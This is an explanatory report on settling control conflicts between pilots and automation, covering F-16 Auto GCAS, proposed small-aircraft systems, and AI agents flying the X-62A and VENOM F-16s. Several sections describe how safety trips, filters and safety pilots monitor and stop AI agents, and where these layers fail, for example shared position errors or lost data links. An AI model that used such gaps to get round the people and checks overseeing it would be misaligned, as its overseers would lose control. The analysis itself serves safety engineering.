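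1. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, with a roll to wings-level and then a 5 g pull-up.
2. It scans the terrain map in a fan-shaped area ahead, which bends into a turn if the aircraft is turning. It divides the area into strips and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side-on profile of the ground.
3. It lays the predicted path over the profile. If they touch anywhere, it starts the recovery.

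The software has to predict the path because a pull-up needs much more height in some dives than in others. If the speed stays constant, a pull-up at *n* g from a dive at angle *γ* loses roughly

height lost = *V*² × (1 − cos *γ*) ÷ (*g* × (*n* − 1))

At 300 meters per second (583 knots), an aircraft pulling up at 5 g loses about 1,000 feet of altitude from a 30-degree dive and 3,800 feet from a 60-degree dive. A system that always took control at 3,800 feet above the ground would interrupt the shallower dive 2,800 feet higher than necessary.

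An Aviation Week writer who flew in the back seat of a test F-16 in 1998 described the recovery in *Ground Collision Avoidance System*. About five seconds before the recovery, two chevrons appeared in the pilot's head-up display and moved toward each other. When they met, a voice called "Fly-up!" and the autopilot took over. If the aircraft was upside down with its nose low, the autopilot first pushed the nose toward the sky. It then rolled the aircraft at 180 degrees per second and increased the pull by about 4 g per second. In one demonstration, the push threw a data cartridge through the cover of its case and into the canopy. Once the aircraft was clear of the terrain, the voice said "You got it!" and the autopilot returned control to the pilot.

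In 2016 the system saved a student pilot who had blacked out in a turn of more than 8 g. According to *Auto-GCAS at work*, a forum post that reproduces an Aviation Week report, his F-16 was in a 55-degree dive while his instructor called for him to recover. Auto GCAS began the recovery at 8,760 feet and 652 knots. The aircraft descended to just under 4,400 feet before climbing, according to Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery*.

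### Preventing collisions comes third

The system has three main requirements, which Airman Magazine, an Air Force publication, explains as follows:

- Do no harm. The system must not make the aircraft lose control, exceed the limits of the aircraft or pilot, or put them in danger.
- Do not interfere. Pilots must be able to fly low, attack ground targets, dogfight and fly in close formation without interruption.
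- Prevent collisions. The system must maneuver the aircraft away from the ground.

The requirements are listed in order of priority. Griffin and colleagues explain that the system becomes inactive when preventing a collision might violate either of the first two.

This order determines what the software does when a sensor may be wrong. In an example from the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, a guide to an open-source version, the software turns itself off if it cannot verify the aircraft's attitude. A recovery based on a false attitude could pull the aircraft into the ground. On the F-16, monitors inside the flight control system check the health of the other components before allowing a recovery. The terrain map can therefore run on an ordinary computer with no backup, while the part that moves the control surfaces runs on redundant computers.

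Because of the second requirement, the system goes into standby when the pilot lowers the landing gear. Every landing is a descent toward the ground, and a study found that a version that worked with the gear down would probably interrupt normal landings. Auto GCAS therefore does not protect a pilot who flies into the ground on final approach.

The system ranks collision prevention last among its priorities because a pilot is no worse off if it stays off than in an aircraft without it, while a false 5 g pull-up in close formation could kill two pilots who were flying safely. MCAS on the 737 MAX, by contrast, kept acting on data from one faulty vane. The drawback of staying off is that pilots could lose the protection when their instruments are failing, which is when they may be more likely to become disoriented.

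### The 0.3-second override

Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so the team testing the 1998 F-16 at first let them override a recovery at any time. The tests changed the team's mind. Mark Skoog, the Air Force's test director for the aircraft, said that even the slightest override in the wrong direction sent it below the minimum altitude the pilot had set. In some recoveries, a 0.3-second override made the aircraft lose hundreds of feet of altitude.

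The aircraft's speed makes this plausible. In a simulated blackout during the 1998 demonstration, the aircraft was descending at about 900 feet per second when the recovery began. At that rate it would lose 270 feet in 0.3 seconds, even if the pull-up then resumed at full strength. The recovery's lowest point was 280 feet above the set minimum, so a brief tug on the stick could have used up nearly all the margin.

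The team therefore changed the arbitration rule so that the aircraft ignored the pilot's roll and yaw inputs during a recovery. The pilot could still add to the pull, up to the angle-of-attack limit, and could cancel the recovery by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the stick or pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force.

The new rule treats inputs differently depending on how they would affect the recovery. Pulling harder usually helps, so the aircraft accepts it. Rolling away from wings-level points the lift sideways, so the aircraft ignores it unless the pilot first deliberately cancels the recovery. The main weakness is that a push on the stick can cancel the recovery, so an object jammed against the stick, like the camera on the RAF Voyager, could cancel one that the pilot needed. A pilot who sees that a turn would be safer than a climb also has to cancel before turning.

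### What the fielded F-16 does

The Air Force began fielding the system on the F-16 in 2014. Public accounts of that version agree with the 1998 rule as far as they go:

| Pilot's action during a recovery | 1998 test F-16 | Evidence on the production system |
|---|---|---|
| Rolls or yaws | Aircraft ignores it | Software can cancel pilot inputs, but the accounts do not name the axes |
| Pulls | Aircraft adds it to the recovery | A student's pull raised the load above 5 g in 2016 |
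| Cancels | Paddle switch or 19-pound push | Pilot can end the recovery at any time, but the accounts do not name the control |

*Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012), an Air Force article about tests of the production design, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* both describe a pilot override that cancels the recovery. On blending pilot and software commands, Griffin and colleagues write that the software needs to send its own pitch, roll and yaw commands and "at times cancel out pilot inputs". In the 2016 incident, the student regained consciousness after the recovery had begun and pulled back on the stick, which briefly raised the load from 5 to 9.1 g. This shows that the fielded system lets a pilot pull harder during a recovery.

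A pilot who knows they are disoriented can also start the same kind of maneuver by hand, using the Pilot Activated Recovery System. According to The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016), Auto GCAS cannot move the throttle. The 1998 version called "Power!" when the aircraft was too slow to climb properly, which would not help an unconscious pilot.

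### Measuring what pilots would call a nuisance

A system that often takes control unnecessarily may save no one, because pilots may switch it off. Huffman, Skoog and colleagues warned in *Application of Ground Collision Avoidance System Nuisance Criteria* (1998) that pilots quickly learn to ignore false ground warnings or switch the equipment off. At the time, there was only one criterion for when pilots begin to see a warning as a nuisance.

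The test team needed to know how long pilots would wait before pulling up themselves. Test pilots flew at the ground or a mountainside and squeezed a trigger to start the recovery when they reached what they called their "comfort level". They typically did so with about 1.5 seconds to spare. An automatic recovery that comes much earlier interrupts a pilot who still has the situation under control, so the system has to act within a very short period.

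The team also flew ordinary missions and watched for unwanted recoveries. In the 1998 demonstration, test pilot Prosser set the minimum altitude to 50 feet and flew about 200 feet above the desert at 520 to 560 knots. He crossed ridges and power lines and sometimes flew upside down. The system never intervened. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one flight by a pilot who knew exactly how the system worked.

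Testing resumed on a newer F-16 and included more than 2,000 automatic recoveries by 2010, according to Fabara. Airman Magazine reports 1,670 recoveries over 103 flights, with no failures. Engineers then adjusted the path predictions, the recovery maneuver, the altitude buffers and the cockpit displays to increase protection and reduce nuisance activations.

Pulling up harder also helps prevent nuisance activations. In the formula above, a 2 g pull-up loses four times as much height as a 5 g one, so a gentler system has to take control much earlier. Suplisson (2015), in *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)*, describes the qualities the Air Force wanted as "aggressive and timely". She points out that a roll and hard pull suits fighters but not transports, tankers or bombers, which climb less well and may have to turn away from a mountain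 instead.

### Twelve pilots saved

*Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated Air Force Research Laboratory page, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. The count was eight pilots and seven aircraft in 2019, the year the system entered service on the F-35. In 2012, the Air Force expected it to save 10 people over the remaining life of the F-16.

Counting saves requires judging whether the pilot would otherwise have crashed, which is easy for an unconscious student but harder for someone who might have pulled up a moment later. The accident record is better evidence. The Air Force had 34 F-16 ground-collision accidents between 1992 and 2004, or two to three a year, and 24 people died in them. The FAA VAIL Project says the F-16 had none in more than eight years after the system was installed. Even if less flying had halved the old rate, about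 ten accidents would have been likely over that period, so luck is unlikely to explain the change.

Still, the project is developing a similar system and does not list the accidents it checked. Its claim also cannot cover every F-16, because older ones with analog flight computers could not run the original software. Even with no ground collisions on record, the system cannot prevent every crash near the ground. It would not have intervened when an F-35 bounced on landing at Eglin with its landing gear down.

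### A plan for small aircraft

*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024), a study sponsored by the FAA, describes how a manufacturer could certify Auto GCAS on single-engine aircraft of up to 6,000 pounds. The plan is not FAA policy. It keeps the same three requirements and would add the system to an autopilot that the FAA has already certified. The autopilot's own limits would still apply, so a bad command from Auto GCAS could not maneuver the aircraft faster than the autopilot normally does. The pilot could disconnect the autopilot at any time.

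These aircraft cannot wait as long as a fighter to begin an escape, because certified autopilots generally pull less than 2 g. To compensate, the software can check several escape routes, such as a straight climb and climbing turns to either side. It then needs to act only when the last safe route is about to become unsafe. LeClair and colleagues consider it acceptable for the software to take control when a civilian pilot has 4 to 10 seconds left to react.

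The plan distinguishes a nuisance activation, in which the system works as designed but acts needlessly, from an erroneous one, in which a fault such as bad terrain data sets it off. A nuisance should need no response from the pilot, while an erroneous activation could cause a collision. The proposed limits reflect this difference:

| Event | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Nuisance activation in cruise | 1 per 1,000 flight hours |
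| Nuisance activation during continuous low flying in mountains | 1 per 10 flight hours |
| Failure to avoid terrain | 1 per 1,000 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, en route | 1 per 100,000 flight hours |
| Erroneous activation that creates a collision risk, near an airport | 1 per 10,000 flight hours |

These limits are looser than regulators would normally accept for such serious failures. LeClair and colleagues justify them with a risk ratio, which is the collision risk with the system divided by the collision risk without it. Suppose 100 aircraft would hit terrain without Auto GCAS. With it, 10 still crash in situations it does not cover, 4 crash despite a recovery attempt, and the system causes 1 new crash. The ratio is 15 ÷ 100 = 0.15, so the system prevents far more crashes than it causes.

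The argument is sound for failed rescues, since those pilots were about to crash anyway, but it is weaker for erroneous activations. General aviation in the United States had 0.98 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours in 2019, so the en-route limit alone would allow about as many dangerous activations as there are fatal accidents of all kinds. The plan therefore depends on pilots stopping nearly all of these activations in time. LeClair and colleagues acknowledge the danger, citing the 737 MAX, whose safety system caused accidents. They call for clear alerts, emergency procedures, strong suppression near airports, and many simulations to find rare faults.

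Two tests of NASA software for such a system differed on how often it interferes. LeClair and colleagues reported few nuisance activations in 53 flights with a research aircraft. But Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, replayed position data from more than 8,000 real flights through the software and found unneeded activations in over 30% of them, or about 0.8 affected flights per hour of data. These activations were mostly around airports, and the triggers included practice touch-and-goes and emergency-landing training. Some came from errors in the recorded heights, so the true rate may be lower. However, the replay covered far more of what private pilots actually do, and the gap between the two results is too large to dismiss. The protection worked well, succeeding in 98.5% of more than 60,000 simulations.

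### Sharing control with a barrier function

Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, propose a different way to divide control. Their software changes the pilot's command only as much as necessary to keep the aircraft above a safety buffer, which they set at 100 meters. It does this without predicting a whole recovery path.

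The method uses a control barrier function, a measure of safety that the computer must keep above zero. Here it is the aircraft's height above the buffer. Waiting until it reached zero would be too late, so the computer also considers how fast the aircraft is descending. At every moment it enforces the rule

upward acceleration ≥ *k*₂ × descent rate − *k*₁ × height above the buffer

and chooses the pitch rate closest to the pilot's that satisfies it.

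Suppose both constants are 4 and the aircraft is descending at 50 meters per second. At 200 meters above the buffer, the rule requires an upward acceleration of at least 4 × 50 − 4 × 200 = −600 meters per second squared. No aircraft can accelerate downward that fast, so the rule does not restrict the pilot. At 50 meters, the minimum is zero, so the pilot can no longer make the aircraft descend faster. At 40 meters, if the aircraft is still descending at 50 meters per second, it must accelerate upward at 40 meters per second squared or more, which is about 4 g.

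Altunkaya and Özkol tuned the constants for different speeds, pitch angles and bank angles so the software would act late and firmly. Separate rules level the wings and limit the angle of attack and load. In simulation, an F-16 model avoided the ground in 849 of 850 random dives. In the one failure, the aircraft started at about 1,120 meters in a 65-degree dive near the speed of sound.

In another simulation, the pilot kept rolling and pushing toward the ground. The software intervened near the buffer, returned control when the danger passed, and intervened again when the pilot kept pushing. The aircraft stayed safe, but the pitch commands switched rapidly back and forth, which the paper compares to chattering. The paper treats this as an acceptable tradeoff for stopping a pilot who insists on diving. But the simulated pilot followed a script, and a real one would feel each change and react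 to it, perhaps by pushing harder. The F-16's system avoids this rapid switching by keeping control until the recovery is complete or the pilot cancels it.

All the evidence for the new method comes from simulation, and the 850 dives were over flat ground. The "nuisance-free" claim rests on a mathematical definition that requires a recovery to use the strongest command allowed and just reach the buffer. The 1998 team instead asked pilots to fly at a mountain and show when they would have pulled up themselves.

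## Aircraft flown by AI with a pilot aboard: the X-62A, test F-16s and the optionally piloted Black Hawk

In December 2022 machine-learning software flew a fighter for the first time, with two people aboard who could take over. The aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a heavily modified F-16 that belongs to the US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base, California. In July 2026 AI software began flying standard F-16s that had been modified under a program called VENOM. Sikorsky, which built the Cyclone helicopter, has developed software called MATRIX that can fly a Black Hawk with two pilots, one pilot or none aboard.

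Auto GCAS takes control from a pilot for a few seconds, whereas in these aircraft the software does most of the flying and the pilot intervenes. The arbitration rule must therefore specify how a person stops the software and what flies the aircraft immediately afterward.

### Two ways to stop the software on the X-62A

The X-62A began in the 1990s as a flying simulator, with computers that could make it handle like a cargo plane or a business jet. Breaking Defense's *Inside the special F-16 the Air Force is using to test out* (2023) describes how an AI test starts. The pilot reaches the right altitude and speed and turns on a simulation of an aircraft's handling. The person in the front seat uses a tablet to load an AI agent, a trained program that chooses the maneuvers. Pushing a button in the cockpit then gives the agent control.

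The safety pilot, an F-16 instructor in the back seat, can shut off the agent and the simulation at any time. Only three people were qualified for that job when the AI flights began. The aircraft can also end the test by itself. The Air Current reports that a system of "safety trips", first proven in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a trip disengages the experimental system, stabilizes the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot.

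When the AI agent is disengaged, the F-16's normal flight controls take over. According to Calspan, a contractor on the aircraft, the experimental software never replaced the original flight-control computer. Unlike the F-35, the X-62A therefore has a second control law that works independently of the one that may be failing. Control passes completely between the agent and the safety pilot, so their commands do not mix. Breaking Defense reports that the pilot can shut the agent off, but does not mention whether applying enough force to the stick would also disengage it.

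A trip can be unsettling. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that "you have to almost take a breath for a second", because the situation still looks bad at first and then slowly improves. Gray knows to wait, but a pilot who had never felt a trip might pull hard on the stick in that second, as the monitoring pilots did in several of the dual-input incidents.

The trips also make testing faster. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory said engineers could change an agent and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. The agent doesn't have to be proven safe first, as long as the trips and the safety pilot can always stop it.

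### Layers around a neural network

A conventional autopilot follows rules that an engineer can read. The agents on the X-62A are trained with reinforcement learning, in which a program makes thousands or millions of simulated flights and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The result is a neural network, a large set of numbers that turns sensor readings into commands. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022), in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control*, note that traditional methods of verifying autonomous control could take hundreds of billions of hours of testing. They examine an alternative called run-time assurance, in which a simpler program monitors the network during flight and intervenes when necessary.

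They worked through a hypothetical test, called Have Leash, in which a neural network flies a wingman into formation with a piloted lead aircraft. The X-62A was one of two candidates for the wingman. The design has four layers:

1. The neural network proposes a command.
2. A filter checks whether the command would bring the wingman too close to the lead or out of its permitted airspace. If so, it substitutes the nearest command that would not.
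3. An envelope monitor, which on the X-62A is the system of safety trips, watches quantities such as angle of attack, sideslip, airspeed, load and the speed of the control surfaces. It corrects nothing. If the aircraft crosses a limit, the monitor ends the trial.
4. The safety pilot watches everything and can take over at any time.

The filter changes the network's commands as little as possible. If the network commands a roll of 60 degrees per second toward the lead and the fastest safe roll is 20, the aircraft rolls at 20. The network stays engaged and may not receive a signal that its command was changed.

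The layers can also conflict with each other. Suppose the filter needs a 6 g turn to miss the lead, but the monitor trips at 5 g. The monitor would switch off the filter halfway through the escape and leave the safety pilot with an aircraft on a collision course. Hobbs and colleagues therefore require the filter to work within the monitor's limits, so it has to start turning earlier.

The safety pilot alone enforces some rules. Within 500 feet of the lead, for example, the wingman's nose should be at least 50 feet behind the lead's tail. The wingman should also stay 50 feet away from the path the lead flew in the last minute, to keep out of its wake. The designers planned to use these rules to train the network toward safer positions, but the software would not stop it from breaking them.

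The main weakness is that the software layers can share a source of error. The filter calculates separation from the two aircraft's reported positions, so it may miss a danger if a report is wrong. The monitor will miss it too, because it checks how the aircraft is flying, not where the other one is. The analysis lists loss of GPS and loss of communications among the possible causes of a collision. If the software misses the danger, the last protection is a person looking out of the window, so the test plan allows flights only in daylight and good weather.

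*Have Leash* was only a plan, but researchers have tried its central idea in simulation. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) put a filter over a neural network that was flying a detailed model of the X-62A toward another aircraft. The filter supplied the evasive maneuver.

### History: the dogfights of 2023

The first AI flights were part of two parallel projects, one run by the Air Force and the other, Air Combat Evolution, by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The AI agents flew against simulated opponents at first, but by September 2023 the X-62A was dogfighting a real F-16 flown by a human pilot.

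The official announcement, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), reports that the team made 21 test flights and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. The team began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights.

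Officials would not say whether the AI or the human pilot won the DARPA-sponsored dogfight. Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024) quotes the program manager, Ryan Hefron, as saying that the test was meant to show that AI agents could be tested safely. He also said that gaps remained between simulation and flight.

Kohler's statement that there were no interventions covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights, and only the pilots' use of their switch, not the automatic trips. Even if nobody had intervened on any of the 21 flights, the sample would be small. An agent that needed rescuing on 13% of its flights would still complete 21 without help about one time in twenty. The team also changed an average of almost 5,000 lines of software per flight, so the flights were not repeated trials of one agent.

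At these speeds, a safety pilot could have done little at the worst moment. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in little more than a second. FAA guidance allowed 737 MAX pilots four seconds to begin responding, which would have been too long here. At close range, safety depended mostly on the agent's training, the gradual build-up and the other pilot. The safety pilot could help only by noticing earlier that the agent was setting up a bad pass.

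### Guardrails: blending the pilot with the software

In September 2024 the school tested Guardrails on the X-62A, a system with a different arbitration rule that mixes the pilot's commands with the software's. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports 14 test scenarios over five flights. Guardrails can in principle supervise an AI agent, but on these flights it supervised a human pilot, who deliberately tried to break the limits it enforced.

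Guardrails keeps predicting what would happen if the aircraft began a backup maneuver now, in this case a level 180-degree turn. It finds the smallest margin to any limit along that path and uses it to set the software's share of control, a number between 0 and 1:

command = (1 − share) × pilot's command + share × backup command

The backup maneuver's share of the command is almost zero when the aircraft is far from every limit, so the pilot flies normally. The share reaches 1 at a limit, where the backup maneuver completely replaces the pilot's command.

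Suppose the software's share of control halves with every 500 feet above an altitude floor. The pilot is pushing the stick forward to command 0.5 g, and the backup maneuver requires 2 g. With the wings level, the aircraft needs about 1 g to keep its flight path from curving downward.

| Margin (feet) | Software's share | Resulting command (g) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 12.5% | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 25% | 0.88 |
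| 500 | 50% | 1.25 |
| 0 | 100% | 2.00 |

The path starts to bend upward at a margin of about 790 feet, although the pilot is still pushing just as hard. As the aircraft climbs, the margin and the pilot's share of control grow, and the nose goes down again.

In flight, when the pilot kept pushing against an artificial floor at 18,700 feet, the aircraft bounced gently up and down above it. This was a milder version of the rapid switching in Altunkaya and Özkol's simulation, but with a real pilot. Singletary and colleagues could have reduced the motion by giving the software more control near the limit, but chose not to because they wanted the pilot to keep enough authority there.

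The pilot always had some share of control in the altitude test, but had almost none at the edge of a geofence, a boundary in the air that the aircraft must not cross. For about 25 seconds the pilot commanded a hard roll toward the boundary, while the software's share of control stayed close to 1 and the aircraft barely rolled. A pilot who had forgotten the boundary might think the controls had failed, unlike a test pilot who was flying at it on purpose and knew why the stick had stopped working.

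Guardrails kept the aircraft within the altitude and geofence limits in all the tests. The load on the aircraft exceeded its limit several times, by fractions of a g, because the actuators did not behave exactly as the software's simple model predicted. The model also ignored wind and treated the angle of attack as zero, and in some tests the aircraft lost speed rapidly. These errors mattered little above a simulated floor at 18,700 feet, but real terrain would require a larger margin. One of the combined tests ended when the pilot took over, so the blended rule still had a complete disconnect as a backup.

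### Live targets and standard F-16s in 2026

The X-62A's AI agents have since begun to find real aircraft with a real sensor, a pod that detects their heat. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights. The target was a T-38 jet (Ryan, 2026, *AI Flies X-62 VISTA Live-Target Intercepts*). The U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School ran two test programs in parallel, HAVE HEAT and HAVE HOLIDAYS, in which the aircraft followed AI commands within limits that its users set (Bennet, 2026, *U.S. Air Force Test Pilot School Completes Two Accelerated X-62 VISTA Test*).

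The VENOM program extends the use of AI agents beyond the X-62A to six F-16s at Eglin Air Force Base, Florida. These aircraft began flying in June 2026, and an agent first controlled one in July, according to the U.S. Air Force's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*. On that flight, a test pilot took off, gave control to the agent and then resumed control to land, Aerospace America reported.

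DARPA (2026) says that the pilot changes between human and AI control "with the flip of a switch". The VENOM kit does not alter the F-16's core software, so a pilot who takes back control is flying a familiar aircraft. According to King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, the kit adds an auto-throttle so the agent can control thrust as well as the control surfaces. A squadron commander quoted in The National Interest's *Coming Soon* said that the pilot can also start and stop specific algorithms during a flight.

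DARPA's announcement doesn't specify a stick force that disengages the agent or list limits like the X-62A's. Engineers planned ground tests to confirm that the agent's commands could not exceed the flight envelope or endanger the pilot, according to Defence Industry Europe's *U.S. Air Force advances VENOM programme to test autonomous capabilities on modified*. It is unclear whether a command that approaches a limit disengages the agent or is just prevented from going further.

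It is also unclear what happens if a surprised pilot grabs the stick before reaching for the switch. The aircraft might ignore the stick, add the pilot's command to the agent's, or disconnect the agent. On the A300 at Nagoya and on the Cyclone, the crew first reacted by moving the controls, and the automation stayed engaged.

| | X-62A, AI flights | X-62A, Guardrails | VENOM F-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
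| How the software gets control | Crew loads an agent and pushes a button | Its share grows as a limit approaches | Pilot flips a switch |
| What ends its control | Safety pilot, or a trip near any of 200-plus limits | Moving away from the limit, or pilot takeover | Pilot flips the switch; automatic limits not described |
| What flies next | Safety pilot through normal F-16 controls | Pilot | Pilot through normal F-16 controls |
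| Pilot's and software's commands | One replaces the other | Blended | One replaces the other; effect of moving the stick not described |

VENOM also has fewer people to catch a mistake. The X-62A has a specially trained safety pilot and a second person to manage the software. The Air Force describes a VENOM test pilot as flying solo, so one person has to monitor the agent, run the test and watch for other aircraft.

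### The optionally piloted Black Hawk

In February 2022, under a DARPA program, a Black Hawk equipped with MATRIX flew at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, with nobody aboard. The flight showed that the software could fly the helicopter, but it could not test how MATRIX shares control with a pilot, including when the pilot disagrees with it.

With a crew aboard, it matters how MATRIX responds when a pilot moves the controls against it. It is unclear how much force, if any, disengages it, or whether it can keep adjusting its commands while a pilot overrides it. The Cyclone is a good reason to find out, because its designers never tested long overrides. A Black Hawk crew landing in dust beside a power line might well hold the controls against the software for ten or fifteen seconds without deciding to switch it off.

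In October 2025 Sikorsky unveiled the U-Hawk, a Black Hawk with no cockpit. This removes the conflict between pilot and automation on board, but someone on the ground still has to be able to stop the aircraft.

### An alert test pilot and a busy squadron pilot

These flights are good evidence that software can fly a fighter through hard maneuvers and that a well-prepared crew can test it without losing the aircraft, but much weaker evidence that an ordinary pilot could take over in time.

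A safety pilot on the X-62A knows when the agent will take control, what it is supposed to do next and how to stop it, and has no more important job at that moment. But DARPA eventually wants pilots to command teams of autonomous aircraft while fighting a battle. Hobbs and colleagues list ways even a test pilot might fail as a last line of defense, including excessive workload, fixation on a target, disorientation and distraction by the autonomous aircraft's own behavior. The first officer of Lion Air 610 had a similar problem, since he was busy with a checklist when the captain handed him control.

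If the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights, the flights produced no data on how quickly they would have done so. To measure that, a test team would have to make the agent fail on purpose, at a moment the pilot did not expect.

Part of the programs' answer is that the safety case for the X-62A never rested on the pilot alone. Gray told The Air Current that every test had been "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying, because the trips protect the aircraft very well. This argument is strong for the X-62A, but it applies to other aircraft only if their trips are equally good, and it does not cover a collision with an aircraft that the trips cannot detect.

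James Valpiani, then commander of the Test Pilot School, told Defense One that the program defined trust as whether an agent achieves its objective while complying with the written norms that human pilots follow. Pilots have to take over less often from an agent that reliably keeps its distance and follows the training rules. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the agency also measured how much pilots trusted the AI while they were busy managing a battle. That is closer to a squadron pilot's situation. But trust is not the same as readiness to take over, because a pilot who trusts an agent more may watch it less.

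VENOM is meant to be more realistic than earlier tests. Valpiani, by then DARPA's program manager, told Aerospace America that the agents in DARPA's X-62A flights had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. The VENOM agents must use the same sensors as any other F-16. The plan is to start with dogfights, move on to fights beyond visual range, and build up to four aircraft against four, which takes a new human pilot perhaps one to two years to master. This will test the agents much more realistically, but it will do so for the pilots only if the program also measures how they take over when they are tired, busy or wrong about what the agent is doing.

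### Uncrewed wingmen

*Northrop Grumman's YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026) reports that the Air Force wants 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032. Anduril's YFQ-44A had made a semi-autonomous first flight a year earlier, according to *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests* (Losey, 2025). The clearest rule for a conflict between such an aircraft and the crew commanding it comes from the Have Leash analysis, which used a piloted wingman as a stand-in. If the lead orders the wingman into a position and the network's path there would bring the two aircraft too close, the filter changes the command, so the safety limit takes priority over the order. The ground station, the lead and the wingman's safety pilot can each stop the test, and the safety pilot has the final say. An uncrewed wingman has no safety pilot, and if its data link fails, the lead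 and the ground station can't stop it either. Only its own limits then keep it away from other aircraft and inside its airspace. Hobbs and colleagues list lost communications as a possible cause of violations of both limits, which makes sense if the wingman receives the lead's position over that link. It therefore needs a planned response to a lost link that does not depend on knowing where the lead is, such as turning away to a reserved altitude.

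## What the cases show about rules for settling control conflicts

The table compares the main conflicts. The fourth column shows whether the crew could tell that something was opposing them, which is harder than noticing that the aircraft was behaving abnormally.

| Case | Who opposed whom | Rule in force | Visible to the crew? | How to end it | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China Airlines 140, 1994 | First officer and autopilot | Override moved the elevator; force could not disconnect the autopilot in go-around mode | Heavy column, but no alert for the moving stabilizer | Disconnect, then trim back | Force disconnect extended to go-around mode above 400 feet |
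| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Pilots and MCAS | Trim switch stopped MCAS, which restarted after 5 seconds | Heavy column and turning trim wheel, but manuals omitted MCAS | Cutout switches, then trim by hand | Two vanes compared, repeats blocked, total trim capped |
| Air France 447, 2009; AirAsia 8501, 2014 | Two pilots | Summed inputs, with a takeover button | Lights and voice, but the stall warning silenced the voice on AirAsia 8501 | Hold the takeover button | Investigators recommended takeover training |
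| ATR 72, 2014 | Two pilots | Linked columns that separate under force | Unusual feel, no alert | One pilot lets go | Manuals revised, design standard unchanged |
| Qantas 72, 2008 | Captain and flight-control computers | Hard limit | Stick had no effect, for no apparent reason | Crew could not; each episode lasted under 3 seconds | Angle-of-attack algorithm redesigned |
| RAF Voyager, 2014 | Camera on the captain's stick, against the co-pilot and envelope protection | Summed inputs and a hard limit | "Dual input" voice alert | Co-pilot holds the takeover button, or captain frees the camera | Safety advice about loose objects |
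| Cyclone helicopter, 2020 | Pilot and coupled flight director | Override without disconnect | No instrument showed the bias | Button on the cyclic | Turn banned, software change agreed |
| F-35A, 2020 and 2025 | Pilot and control law | Control law alone moves the surfaces | Aircraft stopped responding | Pilot could not | Unclear |
| Auto GCAS on a test F-16, 1998 | Pilot and automatic recovery | Emergency takeover | Chevrons and a voice | Paddle switch or 19-pound push | Aircraft ignores roll and yaw inputs during a recovery |

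In every case except Qantas 72 and the F-35s, the crew could have ended the conflict, usually with one button or switch. Most of the crews that crashed used it late, too briefly or not at all. They knew the aircraft was not doing what they wanted but often did not know what was opposing them, and a pilot who thinks the controls are just heavy has no reason to look for a switch.

The last column also shows that manufacturers usually changed the software after a pilot fought a computer. Conflicts between two pilots led mostly to advice and training, although the summing rule and the ATR's flexible linkage were design choices too.

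### One push, six rules

Suppose the automation commands the nose up while the pilot pushes forward with 30 pounds of force for 20 seconds. The two commands are equal and opposite. Whether the pilot should prevail depends on the situation:

- **The pilot is right.** The aircraft is flying 16 knots above its stalling speed. It loses 1 knot every second on its present path, and 2 if the nose rises. Lowering the nose restores the speed.
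- **The automation is right.** The pilot is disoriented, and the aircraft is 400 feet above the ground and descending at 25 feet per second. Lowering the nose doubles the rate of descent to 50 feet per second. Raising it levels the aircraft off.

These numbers are invented, and they ignore the time an aircraft takes to respond. The hard limit here is an envelope protection that commands the nose up. When the pilot is right, the protection is acting on false data.

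| Rule | The pilot is right | The automation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Disconnect on force, at 25 pounds | Pilot recovers | Hits the ground after 8 seconds |
| Override without disconnect | No stall during the push, but nose-up trim builds up | Hits the ground after 8 seconds |
| Summed inputs | Stalls after 16 seconds | Hits the ground after 16 seconds |
| Priority button, pressed after 5 seconds and held | Pilot recovers | Hits the ground after 10.5 seconds |
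| Hard limit | Stalls after 8 seconds | Levels off |
| Emergency takeover that a 19-pound push cancels | Pilot recovers | Hits the ground after 8 seconds |

Some of the successes are fragile. A pilot who pushes with 20 pounds instead of 30 never reaches the disconnect threshold, and so may override the autopilot without disconnecting it. In the earlier worked example, 20 seconds of override used up 10 of the 15 available degrees of elevator, so if the pilot relaxes in this case, the aircraft may still stall.

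The priority button's effect depends on how long the pilot holds it. In the table, the computer sums the inputs until the pilot presses the button, and the aircraft loses 5 knots in that time. If the pilot lets go after two seconds, as the AirAsia captain did the first time, summing resumes. Assuming the speed holds steady during those two seconds, the aircraft loses the remaining 11 knots over the next 11 seconds and stalls after 18 seconds in total.

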